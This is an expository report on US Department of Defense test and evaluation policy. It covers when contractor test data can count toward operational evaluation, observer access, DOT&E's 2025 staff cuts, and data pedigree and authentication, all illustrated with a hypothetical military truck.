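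Contractor data on reliability must meet stricter conditions, because the drivers, roads and mechanics all affect it. Suppose the hypothetical truck failed twice as often in the field as on the track, as in the Stryker panel's illustration. An average of 1,600 miles between failures on the track would then fall to 800 in the field, below the truck's requirement. The evaluator should count the contractor's miles only if soldiers do much of the driving and repair work, on the kinds of road in the mission profile. DOT&E also wanted the test master plan to explain why integrated data would be used to assess reliability, and to state any limits on what those data could prove.

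DOT&E offered this option for reliability requirements too high to test fully in an operational test, and the truck is a marginal case. Under the simplest statistical assumption, 3,000 miles without a mission failure would demonstrate the requirement with 95 per cent confidence. Twelve trucks could cover that distance by driving 250 miles each, but such short runs would reveal little about worn clutches and brakes. The National Academies panel made a similar point about the Stryker, whose operational test would involve many vehicles for a short time, while developmental testing might run a few for much longer. The contractor's 10,000-kilometre axle run could supply some of the missing evidence about wear, although its fixed load and professional drivers would limit what the evaluator could conclude.

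Crew workload is the hardest question to decide. The contractor could put soldiers in the cab and record how hard they work, which might reveal a badly placed switch years before the operational test. But most of the workload in combat comes from driving in the dark behind another truck while listening to the radio and watching for an ambush. A developmental test that included all of these conditions would nearly be an operational test.

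Survival under attack covers whether the enemy can find and hit the truck, what the hit does to the truck and its crew, and how soon they can resume the mission. The contractor can fire fragments at samples of the cab's armour, and the results may help live-fire testers choose their shots. Those results can't establish what happens when a fuelled truck full of ammunition is hit with people inside. Where live-fire rules apply, the Department of Defense requires a test of the complete, combat-loaded system unless the Secretary of Defense waives it. The alternative under a waiver may include component tests, but it also needs validated simulations or other evidence.

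The convoy's mission is to deliver ammunition to the brigade before dawn. Tests of single trucks, however realistic, can't measure how well the convoy does this. For instance, if all forty trucks have to queue at one fuel point, the ammunition may arrive late even though every truck meets its specification.

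## Agreeing the conditions before the test

The evaluator can use the contractor's fuel-range and reliability data for the constructed truck only if the test resembles how the truck is used in the field. A contractor testing its own axles has no reason to arrange this, so the government has to agree the conditions before the test. It does this in the contract, the test master plan and the operational test agency's test concept.

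Under the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on test master plans, an early version of the plan goes into the request for proposals, in which the government invites companies to bid. The test agency must have its test concept ready in time to inform the master plan. Testers therefore have to decide much of what they want before the government has chosen a contractor.

### Data rights in the contract

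The master plan is a signed agreement. The Department of Defense's *T&E Guidebooks and Companion Guides* lists its signatories as the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering or a designee, DOT&E, the service's senior leaders, the lead developmental and operational test organisations, the official who decides whether the programme moves on, and the programme manager. The contractor does not sign the plan, so its only obligations to the testers are those in its contract.

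The Department of Defense manual requires the contract to give testers access to contractor materials, including test plans before testing begins, test data and reports, and a matrix that traces the contractor's tests to the requirements. The contract must also let testers observe tests and give them access to the contractor's facilities, development networks and simulations, and to its suppliers' environments. If the system contains AI, the contract must cover documentation of the training data, the methods and metrics for testing the AI components, and data from evaluations of the algorithms.

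Timing matters most for the test plans, because operational testers can change an event cheaply only while it is still being planned. Access to suppliers matters because the company that signs the contract may not hold the data. If the maker of the hypothetical truck buys its axles from another firm, that firm may have the only detailed record of how they wear.

The Defense Science Board found that some contracts from the late 1990s gave the government no access to the data contractors had recorded. DOT&E's legal right to see the military departments' records is little help if the only copy of the data is on a contractor's server. The government can try to buy the data later, but by then the contractor has no rival for the work and can charge more.

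A contract that promises only test reports is a less obvious failure. The truck's maker could report an average of 1,100 miles between mission failures without listing the breakdowns used to calculate it. The evaluator couldn't tell which incidents the company had left out or who had been driving.

Proprietary file formats cause similar trouble. Under Department of Defense instruction DoDI 5000.98, programmes should avoid them where possible. A programme that needs one must state this in its master plan and get the parties' agreement. The plan must also list any special software needed to read the data. For example, if only the engine maker's software can open the truck's data recorder files, the agency needs either a licence or a copy of the data in a common format. A master plan that doesn't mention formats is a warning sign, since the agency may discover the problem only when the first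 files arrive.

### What the master plan must name

Before 2024, the outline for master plans in DOT&E's *TEMP Format Part III* called for programmes to name the developmental data that evaluators would use, and to state the conditions on pedigree and test conduct that would make those data suitable. The 2024 manual calls for more detail about each event. For an integrated event, the plan must specify which data the operational or live-fire testers intend to use. It must also describe the configuration under test, the operators, the environment, the threats, the number of runs or how testers will decide it, and the sample size. Where appropriate, it must include statistical measures such as power, the probability that a test will detect a real effect of a given size.

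A useful entry for the hypothetical truck might read as follows. Four production-representative trucks will each cover 3,000 miles, using the mission profile's mix of roads and loads. Soldiers will drive at least half the distance and do all routine maintenance using the draft manual. The contractor will record each truck's part numbers and software version, and report every change during the run. The agency intends to use the soldiers' miles to estimate the distance between mission failures, and won't use any of the data to judge crew workload.

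Writing only that contractor reliability data will be used "where appropriate" would make a bad entry. The programme manager could later argue that this wording covers every mile the truck has driven, and a sceptical evaluator could argue that it covers none.

DOT&E has also pressed testers to commit to a method of analysis. Its memorandum on the design of experiments, *Flawed Application of DOE to OTE* (2013), required a clear goal for each phase of testing, and gave the example of characterising miss distance under a range of operationally realistic conditions. Test plans also had to name the response variable (the result testers would measure) and the statistical model used to choose the test conditions.

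The statistical model determines which effects the test can reveal. A model with only main effects treats each factor separately, so a heavy load adds the same amount to the truck's fuel use on any road. A model with interactions allows the load to add more on a steep road. Testers who plan for main effects alone may not have enough runs to detect that interaction afterwards. An analyst who chooses the model after the test can also try several and report the one that makes the truck look best.

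### The test concept

DoDI 5000.98 requires a test concept from the operational test agency before the collection of integrated data begins. The concept contains the design of the initial operational test, which the agency updates at each acquisition decision as results come in. It identifies which contractor and developmental events, and which measures from them, could meet operational objectives. It also matches the agency's reports to the programme's decisions.

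Its most important part for contractor data is a formal process, with criteria, for deciding whether the data are appropriate and adequate. Data can be appropriate without being adequate. If soldiers drive a production truck on the right roads for 500 miles without a breakdown, the data are appropriate, but 500 miles is far too short a distance to establish an average of 1,000 miles between failures. The Department of Defense calls this process data scoring. It is separate from the scoring of incidents, in which testers decide whether a breakdown counts as a failure.

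For major programmes, section 4171 bars the contractor from helping to set the criteria for the operational evaluation. The contractor can negotiate what data it will hand over and how it will run the shared event, but the government decides which data count. If the concept is dated after the first shared run, the agency may have written its criteria when the results were already available.

### Approval and concurrence

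DOT&E's control varies by document. For programmes on its oversight list, the Director must approve the master plan and the plans for operational and live-fire tests. DOT&E staff review test concepts and give "a decision on concurrence", meaning they agree or decline to agree.

An operational test on a listed programme can't begin without an approved test plan and master plan. DoDI 5000.98 sets no such ban when the staff haven't concurred with a concept, and doesn't specify what happens if they refuse. An agency could presumably start collecting integrated data over their objections, but this would be risky because the agency will later need the Director's approval for the operational test that those data are meant to shorten.

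The instruction names no approver for the plan of an integrated event, and the Department of Defense manual leaves the choice to each programme. The programme's master plan must contain a matrix showing every test event and, for each, the organisation that will deliver the plan, the reviewers and the approving authority. DOT&E has indirect control over this choice for listed programmes, because it can refuse to approve a master plan that gives the decision to the wrong people. Each service also has its own test regulations, which may add requirements. If the matrix leaves the approving authority blank for an integrated event, nobody has yet decided who approves its plan.

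Some integrated events are operational assessments, early trials in which an agency forms a preliminary view of a system. These count as operational testing, so DOT&E must approve their plans for listed programmes. The rule predates the current instruction. Defense Acquisition University's *Operational Testing* reproduces the 2020 version, which allowed operational assessments to include developmental results if testers had obtained them under operationally realistic conditions.

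### Data from an event nobody approved

Suppose the contractor ran the truck for 5,000 miles before the agency had written its concept, and the results look useful. DoDI 5000.98 requires a readiness review before an operational test to examine contractor, developmental and integrated results and whether they qualify for operational purposes. It also directs the agencies to use all relevant test data in their evaluations. It doesn't repeat the old ban, criticised by the Defense Science Board, on using data from combined tests without DOT&E's prior approval. The instruction therefore appears to allow evaluators to use data from an event without that approval if the data meet the criteria.

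Cybersecurity testing provides a precedent. DOT&E's *Clarification of Procedures for OTE of IA in Acq Progs* (2010) allowed evaluators to use an existing penetration test, in which specialists try to break into a system, instead of a new one. The existing test had to be less than a year old, but another organisation could have run it. The evaluators needed enough information to understand the threat it had imitated and to verify that the test was adequate. The operational test agency still had to assess the results in its own report.

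The rule for business systems is stricter. According to Defense Acquisition University's *Defense Business Systems (DBS)*, DOT&E should approve both the level of testing and the use of test data for systems on the oversight list.

Accepting data after the test is a poor substitute for agreeing the conditions beforehand, even where the rules allow it. Soldiers drove during those 5,000 miles only if the contractor invited them, and nobody can now add measurements the contractor didn't take. An evaluator who still wants the data should apply criteria already written for similar events, preferably before seeing how many failures there were.

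### What binds the testers afterwards

The programme office and the agency must submit final documents to DOT&E at least 30 calendar days before the decision the document supports or the start of the test. They can change this timetable if DOT&E's staff agree. The 2020 instruction called for operational test plans 60 days before the test, live-fire plans 90 days before, and a concept briefing at least 180 days before. The shorter deadline suits fast programmes, but it leaves less time to correct a plan once soldiers and ranges are booked. To compensate, the current rules require the parties to share drafts "early and often".

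For programmes outside DOT&E's list, the official who decides whether the programme moves on also approves the master plan, normally on the same 30-day timetable. There too, the operational test can't start until that official has approved the plan and its projected funding.

Once a test is under way, the agency can't drop parts that prove inconvenient. In December 2012 Michael Gilmore, then the Director of DOT&E, told the heads of the services' test agencies to stop making unilateral changes. His memorandum, *Changes to Approved Operational Test Plans* (2012), required them to complete every element of an approved plan, barring significant unforeseen circumstances. If they couldn't, they had to get DOT&E's concurrence before running the revised events. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported the memorandum at the time as new guidance.

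Gilmore regarded some variations as insignificant, such as running events in a different order. This is usually reasonable, but order can affect the results. If the soldiers in the constructed truck example do all the easy daytime convoys first, they will know the vehicle well by the time they drive at night. Under the 2020 instruction, the test plan was to detail the order of events if the master plan had identified it as affecting the analysis.

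DoDI 5000.98 now contains the main rule of the 2012 memorandum. For a listed programme, testers must consult the agency's commander and get DOT&E's concurrence before they revise or add to an approved plan, and the test lead must record and sign the changes. If the test lead can't reach DOT&E's representatives on site before a changed event is due, it may go ahead, but the lead must inform DOT&E as soon as possible. The 2020 version also let testers change an event already in progress without concurrence, but the 2024 text omits this exception.

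A test is also incomplete if testers lose, corrupt or fail to collect required data, unless DOT&E waives the requirement. Suppose the truck's test plan calls for ten night convoys, and the data recorders fail during two of them. The trucks may have delivered every round of ammunition, but the agency must still repeat those two convoys or ask for a waiver. Without this rule, a test team that was short of time could quietly count the unrecorded convoys as successes.

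These restrictions apply to operational and live-fire tests. A contractor that changes its own endurance run doesn't need DOT&E's consent, even if the agency planned to use the data. DoDI 5000.98 requires only that the records submitted with the data include deviations from the agreed plan. If the truck's maker replaces the soldiers with factory drivers halfway through, the agency can refuse to count the remaining miles, but it can't make the company bring the soldiers back unless the contract provides for that.

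### Why the criteria come before the results

Choosing which data to count after seeing the results favours the answer the chooser wants, even if everyone is honest. Suppose the hypothetical truck completes five runs of 2,000 miles each, with one, two, three, two and four mission failures. It has averaged about 833 miles between failures, with 12 failures in 10,000 miles, and misses its requirement of 1,000. The programme office then points out that the last run took place in unusually deep mud. Without that run, the truck has eight failures in 8,000 miles and meets its requirement exactly.

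The mud may well have been unusual, but nobody in the programme office had a reason to check whether the first run, which had only one failure, took place on unusually dry ground. If it did, and the evaluator excludes both runs, the remaining three have seven failures in 6,000 miles. That is an average of about 857 miles between failures, so the truck falls short again. A limit on mud depth, written down before the first run, would have applied equally to good and bad results.

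The problem gets worse when there are more data to choose from. Suppose a truck that doesn't meet its requirement has a 20 per cent chance of passing any single run by luck. If the programme office can pick the best of three independent runs, the truck's chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Integrated testing makes more results available, so agreeing the criteria in advance becomes more important.

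Agreeing the criteria before the test also protects the contractor, because an evaluator who distrusts the company could otherwise find something wrong with every successful run. The evidence may still be poor if the criteria are too lax, and even strict ones may omit a condition that later proves important. If an evaluator has to depart from the agreed criteria, the report should give the result under both the original and the changed criteria.

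### The programme manager's objection

Programme managers can reasonably object that the design will change. A master plan written before the contract award may describe a truck that is never built, and the manager then has to reopen an agreement with seven signatories. This will happen more often with more exact plans.

The Department of Defense manual addresses part of this objection. Programmes update their master plans, as appropriate, at each acquisition decision and after major changes in funding or capability. Distant events need less detail than those about to begin, and the plan may describe how testers will determine an event's scope instead of fixing it in advance. Programmes also tailor the plan to their acquisition route and risks. DOT&E's earlier *Intro to DOTE TEMP Guidebook 3.1* similarly told programmes to use common sense in applying the guidance, and committed DOT&E to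 judging plans by their content and not their format.

Each update still needs approval, which takes time, and DOT&E has had fewer people to review updates since the 2025 cuts. Updates can also allow people to choose the rules after seeing the results, which advance criteria are meant to prevent. Suppose the truck's maker fits a new gearbox after the second endurance run. The agency should change the plan for the next run, and it must review the data it has already accepted. The programme office will probably want to discard the old gearbox's failures and keep the same trucks' trouble-free miles. An update that does this only after a bad run deserves suspicion. A fair update would apply a single rule to all the old miles, including the successful ones, and set the criteria for the new gearbox before anyone drives it.

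## Watching the test and obtaining the raw data

Criteria written in advance are of little use to an evaluator who doesn't know what happened during the test. In the hypothetical truck example, the agency can refuse to count the factory drivers' miles only if it learns that they drove in place of the soldiers. It needs an observer at the track or records that show who was driving, and preferably both.

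### What an observer adds

Suppose the truck's maker reports a run of 2,000 miles with two mission failures. That averages 1,000 miles between failures, which exactly meets the requirement. An observer might have noticed several things that the report leaves out. On two mornings a truck wouldn't start, so the team abandoned the run and began again with a spare. A company engineer rode in the cab and told the soldier driving to rest the engine before a long climb. Mechanics tightened a leaking hose every evening, although the manual doesn't mention it. They loaded new engine software on the third day, and the track staff levelled the road after heavy rain.

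If the two abandoned runs count as mission failures, the average falls to 500 miles. An ordinary transport company wouldn't have the engineer's advice or know about the hose. The new software changed the truck slightly partway through the test, and the levelled road may have made the later miles too easy. Evaluators can argue afterwards about whether a truck that won't start has failed its mission, but only if someone recorded the incident.

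A company may leave a fault out of its records without being dishonest. Engineers measuring axle wear, for example, may see no reason to write down a faulty starter motor, because it has nothing to do with their measurement.

An operational test can raise similar doubts. GAO's *Navy Acquisition* (1992) reviewed the operational evaluation of the AN/BSY-1, a submarine combat system that IBM built. When the system's software failed, the preferred remedy was to reassign the software, which kept the sonar working normally. Sonar operators often skipped this procedure because it was complicated and they wanted to save time. A count of software faults would not have shown that operators were skipping it.

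GAO also found that IBM and programme office staff had been aboard the submarine on two days set aside for testing. On 1 February 1991 they were there for a trial launch of a Tomahawk missile, and on 11 May they replaced a towed sonar array and repaired a computer that the crew couldn't fix. The rules allowed such visits but required the visitors to leave before testing resumed. Navy test officials said that only authorised participants had stayed, but the Navy had no document to prove it. The test director's journal was incomplete, and he had since left the Navy. GAO could not determine whether the evaluation had been independent. An outside observer could have settled the question by recording when the visitors left.

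The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) gives a more general argument for watching tests. People acting for someone else will do exactly what that person wants only if they are perfectly monitored or bear all the gains and losses themselves. Neither condition holds in weapons programmes. The panel roughly ranked the participants by how much information they have and can use, and placed DOT&E below the programme staff, the contractor and the Pentagon's management. The panel called its account stylised and oversimplified, but it explains why a written report from the better-informed side may not satisfy the evaluator.

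Observers can't be everywhere, and drivers may take more care when someone is watching. The panel also warned that testers influenced by programme staff can lose their independence and may design tests that partly reflect the programme's point of view. An evaluator who spends two years at the contractor's track could be exposed to the same influence.

### The memorandum of May 2010

Michael Gilmore, then the Director of DOT&E, set out his terms for access in *Timely Provision of Test Data* (2010), a memorandum to the secretaries of the military departments. The memorandum, dated 5 May, replaced one he had sent on the same subject twelve days earlier.

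Gilmore expected his staff and any cleared observers he designated to be present while testers prepared for a test and while they ran it. Much of what an observer needs to see happens during preparation, when engineers adjust the equipment and instructors tell the crew what to expect.

He also expected DOT&E to get the same data at the same time as the operational test agency and the organisations supporting it. If DOT&E received the data a month later, the agency might already have settled on an explanation for a bad result, and DOT&E would have less time to check that explanation before the production decision. His staff could ask for any further data they considered necessary.

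Their assessment was to cover both raw and processed data. In the truck example, the raw data might be the vehicle's speed at every second, and the processed data a table of journeys and stops. If the contractor's software ignores stops shorter than five minutes, to exclude traffic lights, the table will omit a four-minute engine stall. An average in the AN/BSY-1 evaluation was misleading in a similar way. The mean repair time for 12 failed parts was 176 minutes, 85 per cent longer than the requirement allowed. But the submarine carried no replacements for two of the parts, so for those the testers timed only how long the crew took to find the fault, and the average understated how long it would take to get the system working again.

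DOT&E would normally request data through the operational test agency, for efficiency, but its staff could also go directly to other organisations in the Department of Defense. Any organisation that analysed data for a test agency had to share them with DOT&E and talk freely with its staff. Nobody could exclude DOT&E staff from data review sessions between the agency and its supporting organisations. Gilmore made the agency responsible for writing this access into the relevant contract or memorandum of understanding.

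Under the last paragraph, DOT&E's analysts would consider data from contractor and developmental tests, whether or not a programme's testing was fully integrated. They were to have the same access to those data and records as to operational test data. A programme office therefore couldn't withhold an embarrassing contractor result from the evaluators by declining to call the test integrated.

The memorandum requires access to contractors' data but does not explicitly extend the right to send observers to contractors' tests. It also binds the military departments, not the companies, so access to a contractor's plant still depends on the contract.

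The current instruction, DoDI 5000.98, is weaker on timing than Gilmore's rule, under which evaluators would see the data as soon as the test agency did. It requires datasets, including proprietary and classified ones, to be promptly accessible to cleared people who need them "as data are made available by program managers". This gives the programme manager some control over when the evaluators see the data.

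### Attending the contractor's tests

The instruction requires operational test agencies to work within the system's development schedule, throughout the programme, to "observe and collect applicable data" from contractor, developmental and live-fire events. The programme manager must involve them so that contractor and developmental tests take account of what the operational testers need. Live-fire organisations must oversee the contractor's live-fire planning and results.

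The instruction sets no minimum number of visits, and the word "applicable" lets an agency choose which tests to attend. A sensible agency would base that choice on the measures it wants from each one. For the hypothetical truck, a weighbridge record and an equipment list may be enough to confirm the payload. An observer is worth sending to the reliability run because the result depends on who drives, who makes the repairs and what help they get.

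Department-wide rules do not forbid evaluators from accepting a contractor test that no government tester watched. According to DOT&E's published answers on the instruction, evaluators can use contractor data in an operational assessment if DOT&E validates the data as representative. DOT&E warns, however, that contractor tests often lack operationally realistic conditions. The Department of the Air Force's *Administrative Changes to DODI 5000.89_DAFI 99-103, Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) defers to DoDI 5000.98 for the Pentagon's operational and live-fire test policy, so the same general rule applies there. The Army and Navy may set stricter terms in their own regulations.

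DoDI 5000.98 does not list acceptable substitutes for an observer either. The agency has to decide what it will take when it writes its criteria for accepting data. For the constructed truck, it might ask for three things:

- **Recorder files** with the speed, distance, engine temperature and time of every stop. These show that a truck stopped for 40 minutes, but may not show why.
- **Video from the cab**, which shows whether a soldier or a factory driver was at the wheel. It won't show what an engineer told the driver beforehand.
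- **An audit of the parts store.** If the store issued three starter motors and the repair log lists one replacement, the contractor has something to explain. An audit can't reveal a repair that needed no parts, such as tightening a hose.

Together these would catch most of the omissions in the earlier example, though probably not the engineer's advice. Occasional unannounced visits would help catch it, if the contract allows them.

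Instruments can also record what observers cannot see. In the AN/BSY-1 evaluation, 56 per cent of the torpedoes that missed did so because the torpedoes themselves failed. An observer aboard the submarine would have seen only that they missed, but test officials told GAO that they could work out from the range's instruments whether those torpedoes would have hit if they had continued on course.

Some uses of contractor data require less trust. DOT&E suggests using the data to choose scenarios for the operational test, to identify important factors and unusual cases, and to learn more about software, AI components and how well the parts of a system work together. Suppose data from an unobserved run suggest that the hypothetical truck overheats on long climbs. The evaluator can add long climbs to the operational test, and if the contractor was wrong, the Army loses the fuel used on them. Dropping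 the climbs because the contractor reported no overheating would be much riskier, since the operational test could then miss a real fault.

### The failures of the 1980s

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, but GAO's *Testing Oversight* (1987) found that the office observed only a limited number of operational tests and generally analysed the services' test reports instead of the results themselves. The office was also not fully aware of conditions that had influenced the results. According to the National Research Council, DOT&E in many cases copied its reports to Congress verbatim from service documents.

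Accounts of the response differ. The National Research Council wrote that DOT&E officials agreed with all of GAO's findings and blamed a shortage of staff. In *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (1989), Frank Conahan, a senior GAO official, told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon, in its official reply, generally disagreed with the main findings. He said this surprised GAO because DOT&E's own officials had acknowledged the findings when they commented on the draft. Both accounts may be right, if the office accepted the criticism and the department then rejected it. Conahan also reported that two years later DOT&E still had no established procedures for observing tests and no reliable records of the tests it had observed.

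In a 1988 review of six weapon systems, GAO concluded that operational testing under DOT&E's oversight was methodologically inadequate, and that its findings tended to be more favourable than performance in combat would probably justify. More visits would not have solved all of these problems, because some came from limits on time, resources and safety.

By the time of the AN/BSY-1 evaluation, DOT&E was approving test plans properly but still rarely watched the tests. The Navy ran more than 250 tests in about six months. The responsible DOT&E officer and his contractor, the Institute for Defense Analyses, made four visits, and according to records, no testing took place during two of them. DOT&E still judged the evaluation adequate. GAO did not dispute that the system was fit for the fleet, but it couldn't assess how well DOT&E had done its job because DOT&E had never set a required number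 of visits. GAO recommended that the Director decide before each operational evaluation how many visits to make and which tests to watch.

GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) examined 13 cases and found that DOT&E's oversight made realistic and thorough testing more likely. A year later, the National Research Council reported that DOT&E had corrected many of the faults found in 1987 and was relying less on the services' reports.

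### How many people DOT&E lost in 2025

Understaffing became a problem again after the cuts that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered on 27 May 2025. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), allowed 15 military personnel and at most one member of the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of career officials, among the remaining civilians. It also ended all support from contractor staff within seven days. After 60 days, DOT&E could ask for some of that support back, subject to review by the Deputy Secretary.

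Published accounts of the size of the cut vary because they count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 94 people in post before the order, 82 of them civilians. GAO's audit counted 126 authorised civilian posts, which can include vacancies.

| What is counted | Before the order | Limit in the order | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
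| All staff in post, civilian and military | 94 | 45 | 52% |
| Civilians in post | 82 | 30 | 63% |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 | 76% |

Some reports give the new limit as 46, apparently by counting the senior executive separately from the 30 civilians. GAO's office-by-office table lists 89 posts, which is harder to explain. One guess is that the missing 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganisation abolished.

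According to GAO's table, the land and expeditionary warfare group, which would presumably oversee a programme like the constructed truck, fell from 19 posts to 4 and had recovered only to 5 by January 2026. The space and strategic group fell from 14 to 3 but had recovered to 9 by then.

DOT&E's staff shrank faster than its oversight list. Authorised civilian posts fell by 64 per cent between May 2025 and January 2026, even after a partial recovery to 45, while the list fell by 35 per cent. The number of programmes per post rose from about two to nearly four. The ratio is crude because it includes administrative posts and leaves out the contractor staff who had done much of the analysis. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) put the number of these contractors at between 100 and 200.

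DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular programmes, told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Such an officer can attend fewer tests and may not recognise what matters at an unfamiliar one. The officers said the new assignments made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. Military Times pointed out that GAO identified this as a risk but did not confirm that it had happened.

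The office also lost its senior deputies, who had ranked roughly level with two-star generals in dealings with the services. Lower-ranking action officers took over their roles, which could make it harder to get an observer into a test that a programme office would rather keep private.

Programmes that leave the DOT&E oversight list lose much of this scrutiny. DoDI 5000.98 requires a programme's test working group to include a DOT&E representative only if the programme is on the list. According to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, the programmes DOT&E dropped include the Army's Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, which is to supplement or replace part of the Black Hawk helicopter fleet. The Army's own test agency can still watch the aircraft's tests.

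### Who keeps the data

DOT&E's raw data were also vulnerable because the office relied on a repository that the Institute for Defense Analyses manages, and access depended on the institute's contract with the Pentagon. The institute is a non-profit research centre that the Pentagon pays for analysis. It doesn't build the weapons, so it has less of a conflict of interest as custodian than a manufacturer would.

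The two-month disruption to test data came when work under that contract stopped. Some action officers were then trying to take over programmes from colleagues who had just left, so they needed the old records more than usual. DOT&E kept its legal right to the data throughout. The cuts also reduced its secure workspace, which made classified programmes harder to oversee.

GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own repository for digital test data. A government repository would keep data accessible if a support contract lapsed, but it wouldn't help with data that a weapons manufacturer had never handed over.

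### The case for the cuts and the critics' reply

Hegseth's memorandum cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E. He argued that these functions slowed the fielding of the best systems and that cutting them would save more than $300 million a year. In a video reported by DefenseScoop, he said the aim was to get troops what they needed faster. The Pentagon said the change would return the office to its role as an oversight body and place more trust in the services.

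Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary and Pentagon acquisition chief, partly agreed. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine that DOT&E's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make some sense. He considered the office valuable but burdensome, and thought highly of its contractor engineers.

William LaPlante, the acquisition chief under President Biden, replied that someone other than the programme manager or the builder has to confirm that a test was done properly. He said the Air Force's own test centre might lack the influence to get faults fixed. Greg Zacharias, a former chief scientist of DOT&E, said part of its work was to check that testers had run a test correctly and that the data supported their analysis. He predicted that the reduced office would "unquestionably fail". Both men had held senior posts in the system they were defending, but GAO's later findings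 support at least their concern about capacity.

Some of DOT&E's work may well have duplicated what the services do, and Zacharias himself acknowledged that it performed functions nobody had formally assigned to it. But in 1987, one of GAO's main criticisms of DOT&E was that it relied on reports from the services' own test agencies. It may have to do so again if it can no longer send people to tests or analyse the data itself.

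Lawmakers directed DOT&E to report within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. In June it was still analysing its workforce and workload. In a letter on 12 August, members of both armed services committees asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and explain how DOT&E would keep uninterrupted access to test data (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). They cited a provision in the 2026 defence authorisation act that requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's legal duties, including support from research centres. They also reported that by 31 July all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website.

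## Recording where the data came from and authenticating them

Raw data from a contractor's test are of little use until the evaluator can connect them to a particular vehicle, driver and day. Suppose the maker of the hypothetical truck provides a recording of the engine's speed and temperature for every second of a 2,500-mile run. Even if the readings are accurate, the evaluator can't tell whether the run is evidence about the truck the Army is buying without knowing which truck carried the recorder and which transmission it had.

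The pedigree of test data is the record of where they came from and how they were handled. In DoDI 5000.98, the Department of Defense requires this pedigree to be "transparent" and lists what testers must write down.

### What the record must contain

Each item on the list guards against a different mistake.

- **A description of the data, with the conditions and context of collection.** This stops an analyst from using good data for the wrong question, such as applying fuel figures from a level track to a mountain road.
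- **Deviations from the agreed plan.** This entry may be the only notice the evaluator gets that factory drivers replaced the soldiers.
- **A data dictionary**, which describes every field in plain English. A column headed "DIST" could be in miles or kilometres, and an analyst who takes kilometres for miles will overstate the distance by 61 per cent.
- **Unique identifiers** for everything in the data, including vehicles and people. If the company withdraws Truck 3 and calls its replacement Truck 3 as well, two vehicles' breakdowns end up in one history. Identifiers for drivers show whether twenty soldiers shared the work or the same two did all of it.
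- **Every processing step.** An analyst who has the raw files and the list of steps can repeat the work and compare the result with the contractor's table. A mismatch means that someone left out a step or made an error.
- **A named contact** who answers questions about the dataset and maintains it. Without one, gaps in the record can become permanent, as they did when the AN/BSY-1 test director left the Navy.

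Testers must also label preliminary data as preliminary when practical, so that an early figure doesn't reappear in a final report.

The instruction's examples of required metadata don't include the tested system's configuration, meaning the parts and software it contained. Hardware, software, firmware and third-party components appear only in a separate list of things that the programme's data management plan "may" identify. The test master plan must describe the configuration for an integrated event, but that is the configuration the testers intended to test, and only a record made on the day can show what they actually tested. An evaluator who wants part numbers and software versions should therefore require them in the contract and in the criteria for accepting data.

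### A record for the constructed truck

The plan for the hypothetical truck called for four trucks to cover 3,000 miles each. Suppose the company had a fifth truck available and added it, then shortened each truck's distance to finish on time. The pedigree record might look like this.

| Item | Entry (constructed example) |
|---|---|
| Description | Distance, stops, faults and repairs for five trucks over 2,500 miles each, or 12,500 miles in total |
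| Conditions and context | 3 March to 18 April; roads and loads in the mission profile's proportions; 4 to 19 °C; rain on six days; soldiers drove throughout and did routine maintenance from the draft manual |
| Configuration | Part numbers and software version of each truck at the start, with the date and odometer reading of every change |
| Deviations | Five trucks instead of four; 2,500 miles each instead of 3,000; recorder in truck T2 off for 60 miles on 22 March |
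| Data dictionary | "DIST" is distance in miles from the wheel sensor; "DOWN" is hours from the fault until the truck returned to service, including any wait for parts |
| Identifiers | Trucks T1 to T5, with chassis numbers; drivers D01 to D12; recorders R1 to R5 |
| Processing | Removed duplicate records; converted kilometres to miles; merged stops less than 60 seconds apart; kept the raw files |
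| Contact | The company's test data manager, with name and telephone number |

The entry for "DOWN" specifies whether the clock kept running while mechanics waited for a part, which could change the truck's suitability rating. If the company had stopped the clock during those waits, a truck that stood idle for three days could show a repair time of two hours.

### The data authentication group

The company fills in this record itself, so someone else has to check it. A panel called the data authentication group reviews the test data before anyone uses them officially. The Department of Defense defines the group's task as ensuring that the data are complete, accurate, consistent and representative of how the system performed in the tested environment. The group also determines whether the test team properly collected the data and reduced them, which means turning the raw recordings into usable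 figures without distorting them.

The definition doesn't specify who sits on the group or what part the contractor plays. Army Regulation 73-1, the U.S. Army's *Test and Evaluation Policy* (2006), offers some guidance. It separated the roles of the operational tester, the system evaluator and the materiel developer, who is responsible for developing and buying the system. The materiel developer normally chaired the programme's test working group. If that group also served as the authentication panel, the party that most needs a good result would chair it.

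A sensible panel for the constructed truck would have the Army's independent evaluator as chair. The other members might be the operational tester who supervised the soldiers, a government developmental tester, an instrumentation engineer, a statistician and a representative of the programme office. The contractor's engineers know the recorders and the parts better than anyone else, so the panel should question them, but it should then decide without them. On a major programme, giving the contractor a vote would be hard to reconcile with section 4171's limits on its role.

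The truck's panel would first take an inventory of the data. Under DoDI 5000.98, the operational test agency must verify that all the required raw data exist, so the panel needs the original recorder files and the soldiers' logs as well as the company's summary tables. It would then check that the odometer, the wheel sensor and the fuel store's records all give about the same distance.

If the sources disagree or a reading looks impossible, the panel has found an anomaly. According to the Department's definition, the panel analyses anomalies in the system, the instruments, the data and any simulation results. For example, if the recorded coolant temperature in truck T4 jumps from 90 °C to 300 °C within a second, the engine may have overheated, the sensor may have broken, or someone may have converted the units twice.

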